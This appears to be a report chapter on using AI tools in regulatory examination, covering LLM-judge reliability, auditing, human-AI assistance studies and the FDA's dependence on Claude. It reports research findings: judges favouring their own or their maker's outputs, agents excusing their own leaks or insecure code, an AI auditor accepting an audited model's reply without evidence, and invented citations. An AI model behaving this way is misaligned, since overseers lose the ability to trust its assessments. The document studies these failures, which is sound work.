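Adding weaker models to a panel of three frontier models made the panel's errors more independent but also made it less accurate. The mixed panel did better on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where its majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0% for the three frontier models, a difference of only ten pairs. Mixing strong and weak models therefore seems most useful when the strong ones are not much more accurate than the weak ones.

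Other remedies have also had limited success. Kohli tried better ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with a model built specifically to make decisions, and the LLMs repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors.

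Shared errors can also make a test result look more certain than it is. If ten judges compare two models on 100 cases, an evaluator who treats the 1,000 votes as independent will overestimate the strength of the evidence. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, this mistake made a difference between two sets of answers look statistically significant when a proper test did not find it significant. The evaluator can avoid the mistake by counting each case once, however many judges voted on it.

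Panels of AI models can still correct occasional slips. CAISI found that combining several reviewers made its results less dependent on one model's odd verdict. To find mistakes that all the models share, an evaluator needs cases whose correct answer is known from another source, such as a careful human review. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 such cases to choose a voting method. A set that size can reveal a frequent shared mistake, but it may easily contain none of the rare failures that matter most to a safety evaluator.

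### Do models favour their own answers?

A judge model may also favour text it wrote. This is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight current models each answered 620 real questions from doctors. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model wrote which. If a model placed its own answer third and the other seven judges placed it fifth on average, its bias was two places.

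All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places, and the smaller of two Qwen models had the smallest, 0.32. In simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, the average bias was about half as large.

Hiding the models' names did not prevent the bias, which fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when the researchers revealed them. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the study shows how the judges differed from one another but not how often each was wrong.

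Part of this self-preference may be another form of shared error. A model that has learned a wrong drug dose may write it in an answer and then approve it as a judge. A judge may also favor familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of older open-weight models, and no judge saw its own answers. The judges still gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Adjusting for how predictable each judge found the text reduced this family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

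The same study found a larger problem with consistency. Swapping the order of two answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. Evaluators can show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This cancels out a simple preference for the first answer but leaves many comparisons undecided.

An AI examiner can favor its own work even when the criteria are clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models predicted whether computer code would pass particular tests, and the researchers could run the tests to check. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. These errors were rare, since 97% of all its verdicts were correct, but they were heavily concentrated in its own work.

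On a medical test with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative advantage of more than four points out of 100. Pombal and colleagues also tried a panel of five judges from different model families on an instruction-following test. The panel reduced self-preference, mainly because it included better judges, but did not eliminate it.

### Smaller effects in safety tests

Several studies of safety tests have found little or no self-preference. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models on a five-point scale. But judges from OpenAI and Google also scored the Claude models higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After the researchers adjusted for how each judge used the scale, the Claude judge's self-preference was 0.01 points.

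*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether agents break rules to reach a target. It normally excluded each model's judgement of itself, but including these judgements would have changed the verdict in only six of 318 runs and left the ranking of the models unchanged. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found no strong sign that AI judges favoured models from their own family.

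The scoring method may explain some of the difference. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they scored each answer separately. The medical study had judges rank eight answers together, whereas safety evaluators usually score each transcript separately. It may also be easier to agree on whether an agent deleted a file than on which medical answer is best. But GPT-5's errors on the coding tests show that separate scoring and objective criteria are not always enough.

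When several judges are available, evaluators lose little by leaving out a model's judgements of itself, so they have good reason to do this even in safety tests. They can also measure the remaining bias by having judges from different companies score the same transcripts, as *Pressure Reveals Character* did.

### When a model reviews its own actions

Developers often ask an agent to check its own work, and an examiner might rely on such checks as evidence that a system is under control. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that the models were often too lenient when judging what they had just done.

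In one experiment, models wrote software fixes and rated how likely they were to be correct. When a model rated the code in a new conversation, it scored a working fix higher than a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model gave the rating later in the original conversation, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the code.

The effect was larger in some safety tests. In one, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared as its own earlier work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

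Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help, but starting a new conversation helped even with the same model. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the problem seems to come from the action appearing in the model's own turn of the conversation. Tests that use code from other sources can therefore make an agent's self-checks look more reliable than they are.

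A model may also be biased towards the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The study found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

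The bias was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean always favourable about its own company and always unfavourable about the others. The discussions were open-ended, so the result may not apply to sorting documents. The bias matters more if an examiner asks a model to summarise complaints about its maker, and a second summary from another company's model would be a sensible precaution.

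### When the audited model replies

Examiners usually let a company answer their criticism before they decide. In Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rohit Krishnan tested how this affects an AI auditor, using 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and what a company discloses about its AI models. In each case, one model made a decision that had some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the stated policy.

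A second model audited the decision and gave a first verdict. In most cases, the first model could then reply before the auditor gave a final verdict. Krishnan counted a failure if the auditor first objected, received no new evidence, and then found the decision compliant, with or without caveats.

This happened in 12% of cases. When Krishnan reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or a polished explanation in place of evidence, the rate fell to 4%. All the remaining failures concerned disclosures about AI models.

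The experiment is small. None of the 25 cases without a reply produced a false finding of compliance, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 12%. If the other two percentages came from 75 cases each, the reminder reduced the failures from nine to three, which could still be due to chance.

Some of the failures are also debatable. In Krishnan's main example, a model performed poorly for some small-business customers, and the policy allowed such weaknesses if the company disclosed them. The audited model proposed certification with explicit disclosure, and a human auditor might reasonably have agreed.

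Other research suggests that AI auditors can distinguish evidence from an unsupported explanation. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents audited a company whose figures differed from what the audit team expected. The agents kept to the team's estimate when they had only management's explanation. When they also received three supporting documents, most moved between 20% and 70% of the way towards management's figure. These were first verdicts, though, and Krishnan's auditors also usually noticed the missing evidence at first.

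How an argument is presented to a model seems to affect whether the model accepts it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a user presented it as a reply than when the models saw both answers side by side. They were also more likely to accept a reply that included detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning was wrong. An examiner could therefore ask a new model to compare the original finding with the company's reply.

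An auditor should be able to change its verdict. As *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, a judge who never responds to a compelling argument is a bad judge. Krishnan suggests allowing a change to "compliant" only if the company supplies the missing evidence or the auditor explains why it is no longer needed. He has not tested this rule, and he acknowledges that deciding what counts as new evidence can be hard. But the rule would at least give a human supervisor a specific reason to check.

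### The Gujarat audit experiment

Human auditors can also reach the conclusion a company wants, especially when the company pays them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Over two years, the researchers studied 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system:

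- The researchers assigned the auditors at random, so factories could no longer choose them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. The repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported values just below the limit.

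Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a measurement met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, probably because they expected the authorities to receive accurate reports. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

Whoever chooses an AI auditor may influence the result, even though the auditor doesn't need to win the next contract. A developer that can choose among several approved audit tools can pick the most lenient one. A regulator could instead assign the tool, pay for it and repeat a random sample of its checks. The same model would miss many of its own errors, so people or a different method would have to check at least some of the sample.

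### Invented and misread facts

AI tools can also report facts that are not in the record. In July 2025, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa, the agency's AI assistant, cite studies that did not exist. Made-up studies, like the invented quotations in the withdrawn court rulings, are easy to check, but it is harder to notice when a tool misreads a real study.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a Stanford study. They asked just over 200 legal questions and counted an answer as a failure if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4, with no legal database, failed on 43% of the questions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searched a database before answering, failed on 17% and 33%.

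Searching real documents removed about a quarter to three-fifths of the failures. The tools ran on models from 2024, so current ones should do better, but the AI Act test by Virgolin and colleagues shows that a model can still make errors when given the right passages.

In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a financial regulator, asked staff and Llama 2, an open-weight model, to summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI had written some of the summaries gave the human ones 81% of the available points and the AI ones 47%. The AI summaries often missed context or emphasised minor points. Llama 2 is now very old, but such weaknesses are harder to detect than invented sources, because a summary can have them even when every sentence in it is true.

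Asking the AI examiner for exact quotations makes its claims much easier to check. Ordinary software can search the record for each quotation and flag any it can't find, without relying on another LLM's judgement. This catches almost all invented quotations, but a real quotation may not support the claim. A person or a second model has to check that by reading the surrounding text.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because if an LLM summarises a developer's test results and leaves out the one failed test, the summary contains no false sentence to check. It can help to give the tool a fixed list of questions, such as which tests failed and who knew about them. Dubois and colleagues also warn that AI tools for reading transcripts detect explicit signs of a behaviour better than subtle ones. This is another reason to have people check a sample of the records in which a tool found nothing.

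## Whether AI assistance makes up for missing expertise

An AI tool's mistakes matter less if the person using it can catch them. But many examiners use AI because they lack the expertise to do the work alone. Researchers have tested how much AI helps people in this position, mostly by studying law students, doctors and members of the public. Their results mainly concern skill. AI has quite different effects on the other two parts of the expertise gap, resources and access to information.

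### How much lawyers gain

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave 127 law students six realistic tasks, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a contract. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches legal sources before it answers.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that on four of six tasks, o1-preview improved the quality of students' work by about 10% to 28%, and Vincent AI improved it by 8% to 15%. Students also finished five of the tasks 12% to 37% faster.

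Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Students using o1-preview also analysed the law in more depth on three tasks. But the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, and accuracy matters more to an examiner than polish. The exception was a task about a single document that the students had in front of them, where o1-preview improved accuracy.

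Older studies suggest that the least skilled gain most from AI assistance. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law exams with and without GPT-4. Students at the bottom of the class did far better with it, while those at the top did worse. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. The weakest students again benefited most.

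Four law professors at the University of Minnesota saw a similar pattern in 2026 when about 100 students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise memos they had written without AI. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. AI with this effect would help an agency full of beginners more than one that relies on a few experts.

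### Checking creditors' claims

An experiment at Stanford comes closer to an examiner's job, because students had to check what companies had told a court. When someone is sued over a debt and never responds, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court handle as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, spending about four minutes on each.

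In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. In 4% of them, a serious defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the creditor had asked for too much money.

The researchers then built an assistant that searches the filings, about 55 pages per case, and decides whether the creditor has met each of seven legal requirements. It cites passages and tables from the filings, and the software discards any quotation it can't find there. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases either with or without the assistant.

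Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students without it and 93% for the assistant alone. They were also 26% faster than the unaided students. Their small lead over the assistant alone could be due to chance.

The students gained most when they had to find a fact in the file. Errors about the amount of the debt fell by 62%, and errors about the date of the last payment fell by 47%. Questions that required more reasoning remained difficult. In six reviews the creditor hadn't proved who had owned the debt over time, and both groups caught only half of these defects.

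The unaided students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, so they probably did better than a hurried court employee would. But court staff often have months of experience with such cases. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court itself.

### Non-experts judging expert claims

A claim is harder to judge if you couldn't check it yourself even with the file in front of you. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that false claims will be harder to defend against an equally capable opponent.

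In experiments in 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges answer questions when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see, but when nobody had extra information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judges answer without a debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, with 507 people in several experiments. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read the AI's arguments and chose again:

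| What people read or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate between two AI models | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three gains from debate are statistically significant, but the small drop with a single adviser is not. Letting people discuss the debate before they answered produced no further gain. An agency that uses debate should therefore probably have several officials judge it separately and then combine their votes.

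But individuals who had read a debate were still wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both answered about 85% of the questions correctly without any debate. The comparison favours the models, because the study was designed so that about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic. Still, an examiner who only wanted the right answer would have done better to ask one of these models than to judge the debate.

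Other studies have found that people add little to the AI they are supposed to check. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to an AI model, but the model alone scored 75%. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

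Evidence is mixed on whether LLMs can make up for missing expertise among examiners who judge biological risks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that LLMs raised beginners' accuracy on expert-level tasks from about 5% to over 17%. But in a large laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), access to LLMs did not help beginners complete the main series of hands-on tasks, though few people succeeded with or without it. An official with an LLM may be able to follow a developer's biology test but not know which laboratory steps usually go wrong.

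### When the AI is wrong

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong answer when you would have been right without it. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, some mammograms came with a deliberately wrong AI assessment. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that these assessments reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Inexperienced people, who have the most to gain from a good tool, may therefore also lose the most accuracy when it is wrong.

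Citations do not always stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an LLM raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the LLM was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors accepted the correction 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. But when the doctor had been right and the LLM was wrong, the share who kept their own answer fell from 92% without a supporting citation to 35% with one.

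Whether a citation helps overall therefore depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. Applying these percentages to 100 cases in which exactly one of them was right at first gives:

| Cases in which the LLM was right | Doctor's final answer correct, no supporting citation | Doctor's final answer correct, supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 73 |
| 30 | 75 | 48 |

The citation helps if the LLM is right in more than about 57 of the 100. The doctors judged which citations were supportive, so this illustrates the trade-off but doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference. It still suggests why the same tool can help a beginner and mislead an expert. When a beginner disagrees with a good tool, the tool is usually right, but an expert who disagrees may well have spotted a real mistake.

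Over-reliance was a smaller problem in the Stanford experiment, where students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They were looking for facts in a file and could usually settle a question by reading the cited page. People reading a mammogram, or assessing a developer's claim that its model would behave safely in a new situation, have no such page to check.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when this took extra work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts did worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw its verdict or its reasoning. Those who saw only search results, or a debate, did neither better nor worse than people without help, so showing less of the AI's opinion is not an easy solution.

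### What people can do after the tool is gone

A supplier may withdraw an examiner's AI tool, or the tool may be unable to handle a new kind of case. The examiner's staff then need the skills they had before they used it, and some evidence suggests that using AI weakens those skills.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, people practised fraction problems with or without AI and then tried three more without it. Those who had practised with AI solved 71%, while the others solved 77%. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers, who solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap.

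In the Minnesota experiment, by contrast, students who had used AI to summarise five legal sources later wrote better analyses without AI than students who had worked alone. But as Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains, they could consult their earlier summaries, so they may have had better notes rather than better skills. They did no worse than the others on a short test of their understanding of the law, taken without notes or AI.

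All of these effects appeared within minutes or hours. The best-known evidence from longer use comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI, the rate at which experienced doctors found precancerous growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to the study: it covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after the introduction differed, and some other measures did not decline significantly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise concludes that the recent experiments do not establish lasting skill loss.

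Agencies may lose skill even if individuals don't forget anything, because a good tool makes training seem less worthwhile. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this choice about training mathematically. In its example, an organisation with an excellent checking tool detects 99.3% of errors while the tool works, compared with 86.8% for an organisation with a weaker one. But the organisation with the excellent tool stops paying for routine practice, so when the tool first fails, the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the one with the weaker tool.

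These figures come from assumptions, not observations, but the model also shows why an agency must start training before a failure occurs. An agency that always needs the skill of ten practised reviewers, loses 10% of its reviewing skill each quarter, and takes a year to train replacements would have to start with the equivalent of almost 14 reviewers.

Some industries already require practice. Under US rules, nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their licences active. A body that examines AI systems could similarly have its staff review a set number of files without AI. These files could come from the random samples that people should check anyway.

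### Records the examiner can't see

AI tools help least when regulators and courts are missing information about a system. If a developer leaves a failed test out of the file, for example, no tool can analyse that test.

An AI tool can help an examiner notice missing records. For example, it might find an email that mentions "the March results" when the file contains no results from March, and then draft a precise request for them. But without a legal right to the results, the examiner needs the developer's consent to get them.

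Better tools make access more valuable. An examiner that can analyse a whole collection, such as the 20 million ChatGPT logs, has a stronger reason to ask for all of it.

### When both sides get faster

AI saves time for both examiners and developers. Developers can use it to write reports, answer questions and prepare legal objections. Suppose a developer has 100 people on this work and an examiner has ten. If AI makes everyone three times as productive, the developer can do the work of 300 people and the examiner the work of 30, so the ratio is still ten to one.

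The examiner may still be better off. Suppose developers file 20 reports a month and the examiner can check ten:

| | Before AI | Both sides three times as fast, same number of reports | Both sides three times as fast, three times as many reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports filed each month | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Reports the examiner can check | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Change in the backlog each month | +10 | −10 | +30 |

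The backlog shrinks if the number of reports stays the same. But if developers use AI to file three times as many, the backlog grows three times as fast as before, even though the examiner still checks half of the reports it receives. A regulator can prevent some of this growth by limiting the length and number of submissions.

Courts may already be starting to see this problem. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that AI can make complaints cheaper to draft and file, and that more people now represent themselves. There is also evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often. Courts could therefore receive more filings but not better ones. Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may also use AI to file more cases.

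AI assistance helps an examiner more than a developer when checking a claim is easier than making it. In the Stanford experiment, the assistant saved the most time when students could verify a cited fact instead of searching for it. If AI made such checks six times as fast and the developer's work twice as fast, the ratio in the example would fall from ten to one to about three to one.

An examiner can make claims easier to check by demanding exact references, complete test records and code that it can run again. But some claims still take much longer to check than to make. For example, an evaluator could spend months testing a developer's one-sentence claim that its model has no dangerous hidden behaviour.

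### Models that only the developer can use

The example assumed that both sides have equally good AI, but developers can use models that nobody else can buy. In November 2026, Madison Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some employees doubt that the companies can release them safely, and there is debate about keeping future models for internal use.

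If the developer's model made its staff five times as productive and the examiner's model made its staff three times as productive, the developer's advantage would grow from ten to one to about 17 to one. The real advantage could be smaller, because a model that is much better at mathematics may be only slightly better at drafting a compliance report, and a company may hesitate to use a model it finds hard to control.

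The difference matters more when an examiner uses a public model to supervise an internal one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which AI models supervised stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In all four, supervision failed more often when the supervised model was much stronger than its supervisor than when the gap was small.

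Keeping models internal also widens the information gap, because outsiders can't use or test them and may not know they exist. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Examiners would therefore need access to internal models to test them, and perhaps to use them as tools that the examiners control.

### What AI offers the smallest agencies

The strongest case for AI assistance is in the many agencies that have no specialists, where the alternative to an official with an LLM is often an official without one, or nobody, rather than an expert. The legal studies suggest that beginners gain most from AI, and the benefits may extend to technical work. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants did data-science tasks better with AI than without it. A small regulator that could never have hired a data scientist could now run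 a basic analysis.

But cheap access to a model doesn't mean an agency can use it. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence, which provides lawyers to people who can't afford one. The interviewees thought AI could help most with large volumes of digital evidence, but costs, confidentiality risks, restrictive office rules and poor tools held them back. Developing the Stanford assistant also took a team of judges, court attorneys, legal academics and computer scientists. Few small agencies could assemble such a team, though several could share the tool.

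### Who can judge the tool

The main reason to doubt that AI tools make up for missing expertise is that an official who can't assess a developer's safety test is also poorly placed to notice when an LLM has assessed it badly. The official then relies on the tool's explanation instead of the developer's. Von Knebel warns that borrowing expertise without building any inside the agency may increase dependence over time.

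People can measure how often a tool is right without understanding how it works. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students label each of their 188 cases and treated the majority's answer as correct. Each student spent an average of about 14 minutes per case, for a total of roughly 130 hours. A court with a similar set of labelled cases can test every new version of its assistant, and staff who could not have labelled the cases themselves can rely on the result.

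An agency can't replace all its experts with AI, because somebody still has to know the right answers. But a few experts can check a tool that hundreds of colleagues use, and agencies can share those experts. This works for debt cases because trained people can usually agree on whether a document contains a date. For some of the most important questions about frontier models, such as whether a model would sabotage safety research if it were sure nobody was watching, even the best experts don't yet have known answers to test a tool against.

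## How examiners come to depend on suppliers and how they can avoid it

An agency can test an AI tool carefully, train its staff to use it and still lose it within days. Supplier dependence is an examiner's reliance on a company for a tool that it can't readily replace, inspect or run itself. Besides losing the tool, the examiner may reveal too much to the supplier or get a different model without knowing it. Some of these harms have happened, and others are only feared:

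| Harm | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The examiner loses the tool | Happened | The FDA and other US agencies had to stop using Anthropic's Claude in 2026 |
| The supplier sees confidential files, or learns what the examiner is investigating | Feared | The FDA kept its files away from Claude |
| The supplier restricts how the examiner uses the tool, or raises the price | Restrictions have happened; price rises are feared | The EU's cybersecurity agency may use Anthropic's Mythos 5 only for defence |
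| The supplier changes the model without notice | Feared | The Pentagon gave this as a reason to exclude Anthropic |
| The tool judges its maker too kindly | Found in experiments, not in a real examination | Some models discussed their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies' |

### How the FDA came to rely on Claude

The FDA launched its AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. The consulting firm Deloitte built it around Claude, according to *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026), an analysis for companies that submit products to the agency. A government spokesperson told reporters that earlier attempts to use in-house models had been a "failure".

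The FDA announced that its staff were already using Elsa to review plans for clinical trials and choose sites to inspect. It also assured companies that the models did not train on data submitted by industry.

*‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a July 2025 news report by NOTUS, cites an FDA reviewer who said that Elsa had no access to agency files because of concerns about patients' privacy. The reviewer added that the FDA did not want engineers from Anthropic, the supplier, to see the files, and that the engineers lacked the security clearance to work inside the agency.

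This caution protected the files but made Elsa less useful, because staff had to find and enter documents themselves. NOTUS describes a worry that the files could be exposed but does not report a leak.

Elsa also invented FDA guidance documents, one of them so believable that reviewers searched the agency's network for it. One reviewer stopped using Elsa for drug-company letters that cited guidance. Even so, more than 70% of staff had used Elsa voluntarily by December, according to the FDA's internal data.

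### The order to stop using Claude

The FDA lost access to Claude because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

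The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, moved much faster. On 2 March, it told staff they could no longer log in to Claude, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Claude remained in Elsa a little longer, but FDA staff saw a banner saying that Google's Gemini was already available there and would become the main model.

HHS staff could also still use ChatGPT, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. The FDA therefore kept access to AI but lost much of the work it had put into Claude. An employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The employee considered Claude by far the best available tool for serious scientific work and doubted that Gemini could replace it. This was one person's opinion,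 given before the change was complete.

Chew and Yang explain that switching was difficult because Deloitte had designed Elsa's document search, stored data and standard instructions to suit Claude. Engineers would have to adapt and retest all of them. They add that if staff reviewed one application partly with Claude and partly with Gemini, the file might contain conflicting analyses, which the company could use to challenge the FDA's decision in court.

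Other regulators also lost access to Claude, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude from an internal site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The Federal Housing Finance Agency ended all use of Anthropic's products, and several offices in the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, removed Anthropic's products too. It is unclear whether CAISI's evaluators were affected.

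The FDA released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA had by then moved from Claude to Gemini. It had also combined more than 40 data systems into one platform, HALO, which staff can search through Elsa.

The FDA says that Elsa still does not train on companies' data and that agency experts verify its results, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. But the agency relies on Elsa much more than it did in 2025, and losing it now could disrupt how reviewers search the agency's own records as well as leave them without an assistant. Athni adds that HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some, so there may not always be enough people to check Elsa's work, let alone do that work without it.

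It is also uncertain how quickly the FDA will extend its use of AI. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) attributes the uncertainty to turnover among the agency's leaders.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the President's order and the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Lin (2026) noted in her order that the Pentagon could still lawfully switch to other AI suppliers.

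The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, then restored Anthropic's models. In April the government told the court that it had instructed all agencies to stop carrying out the blocked orders and had restored access to Anthropic's products, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The FDA could have returned to Claude but was not required to.

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also ruled that nine agencies, including the nuclear and housing regulators, had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Anthropic's products. She ruled in favour of HHS and the Securities and Exchange Commission on that claim because the evidence did not show that either had made a final decision.

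A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result in a separate case about another Pentagon rule. The judges sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work.

That ruling does not stop the FDA from using Claude, but it may affect which tools the agency can get. A contractor that works for both the Pentagon and the FDA might avoid Claude altogether so it doesn't have to maintain two systems. Before Lin's first ruling, one of Anthropic's partners had switched to a competitor's model for an FDA contract.

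The US government cut off the FDA's access to Claude. Anthropic did not withdraw it, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two could not agree. No contract with Anthropic, however well written, could have kept Claude in Elsa, the FDA's AI tool.

### When one government cuts off everyone

On 12 June the US government disrupted access to AI models far beyond its own agencies. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including the company's own employees, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday and disabled both models for all users that night.

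Officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards in Fable 5, which is built on Mythos. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and that people could get similar help from other companies' models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the government had approved, according to Newsday.

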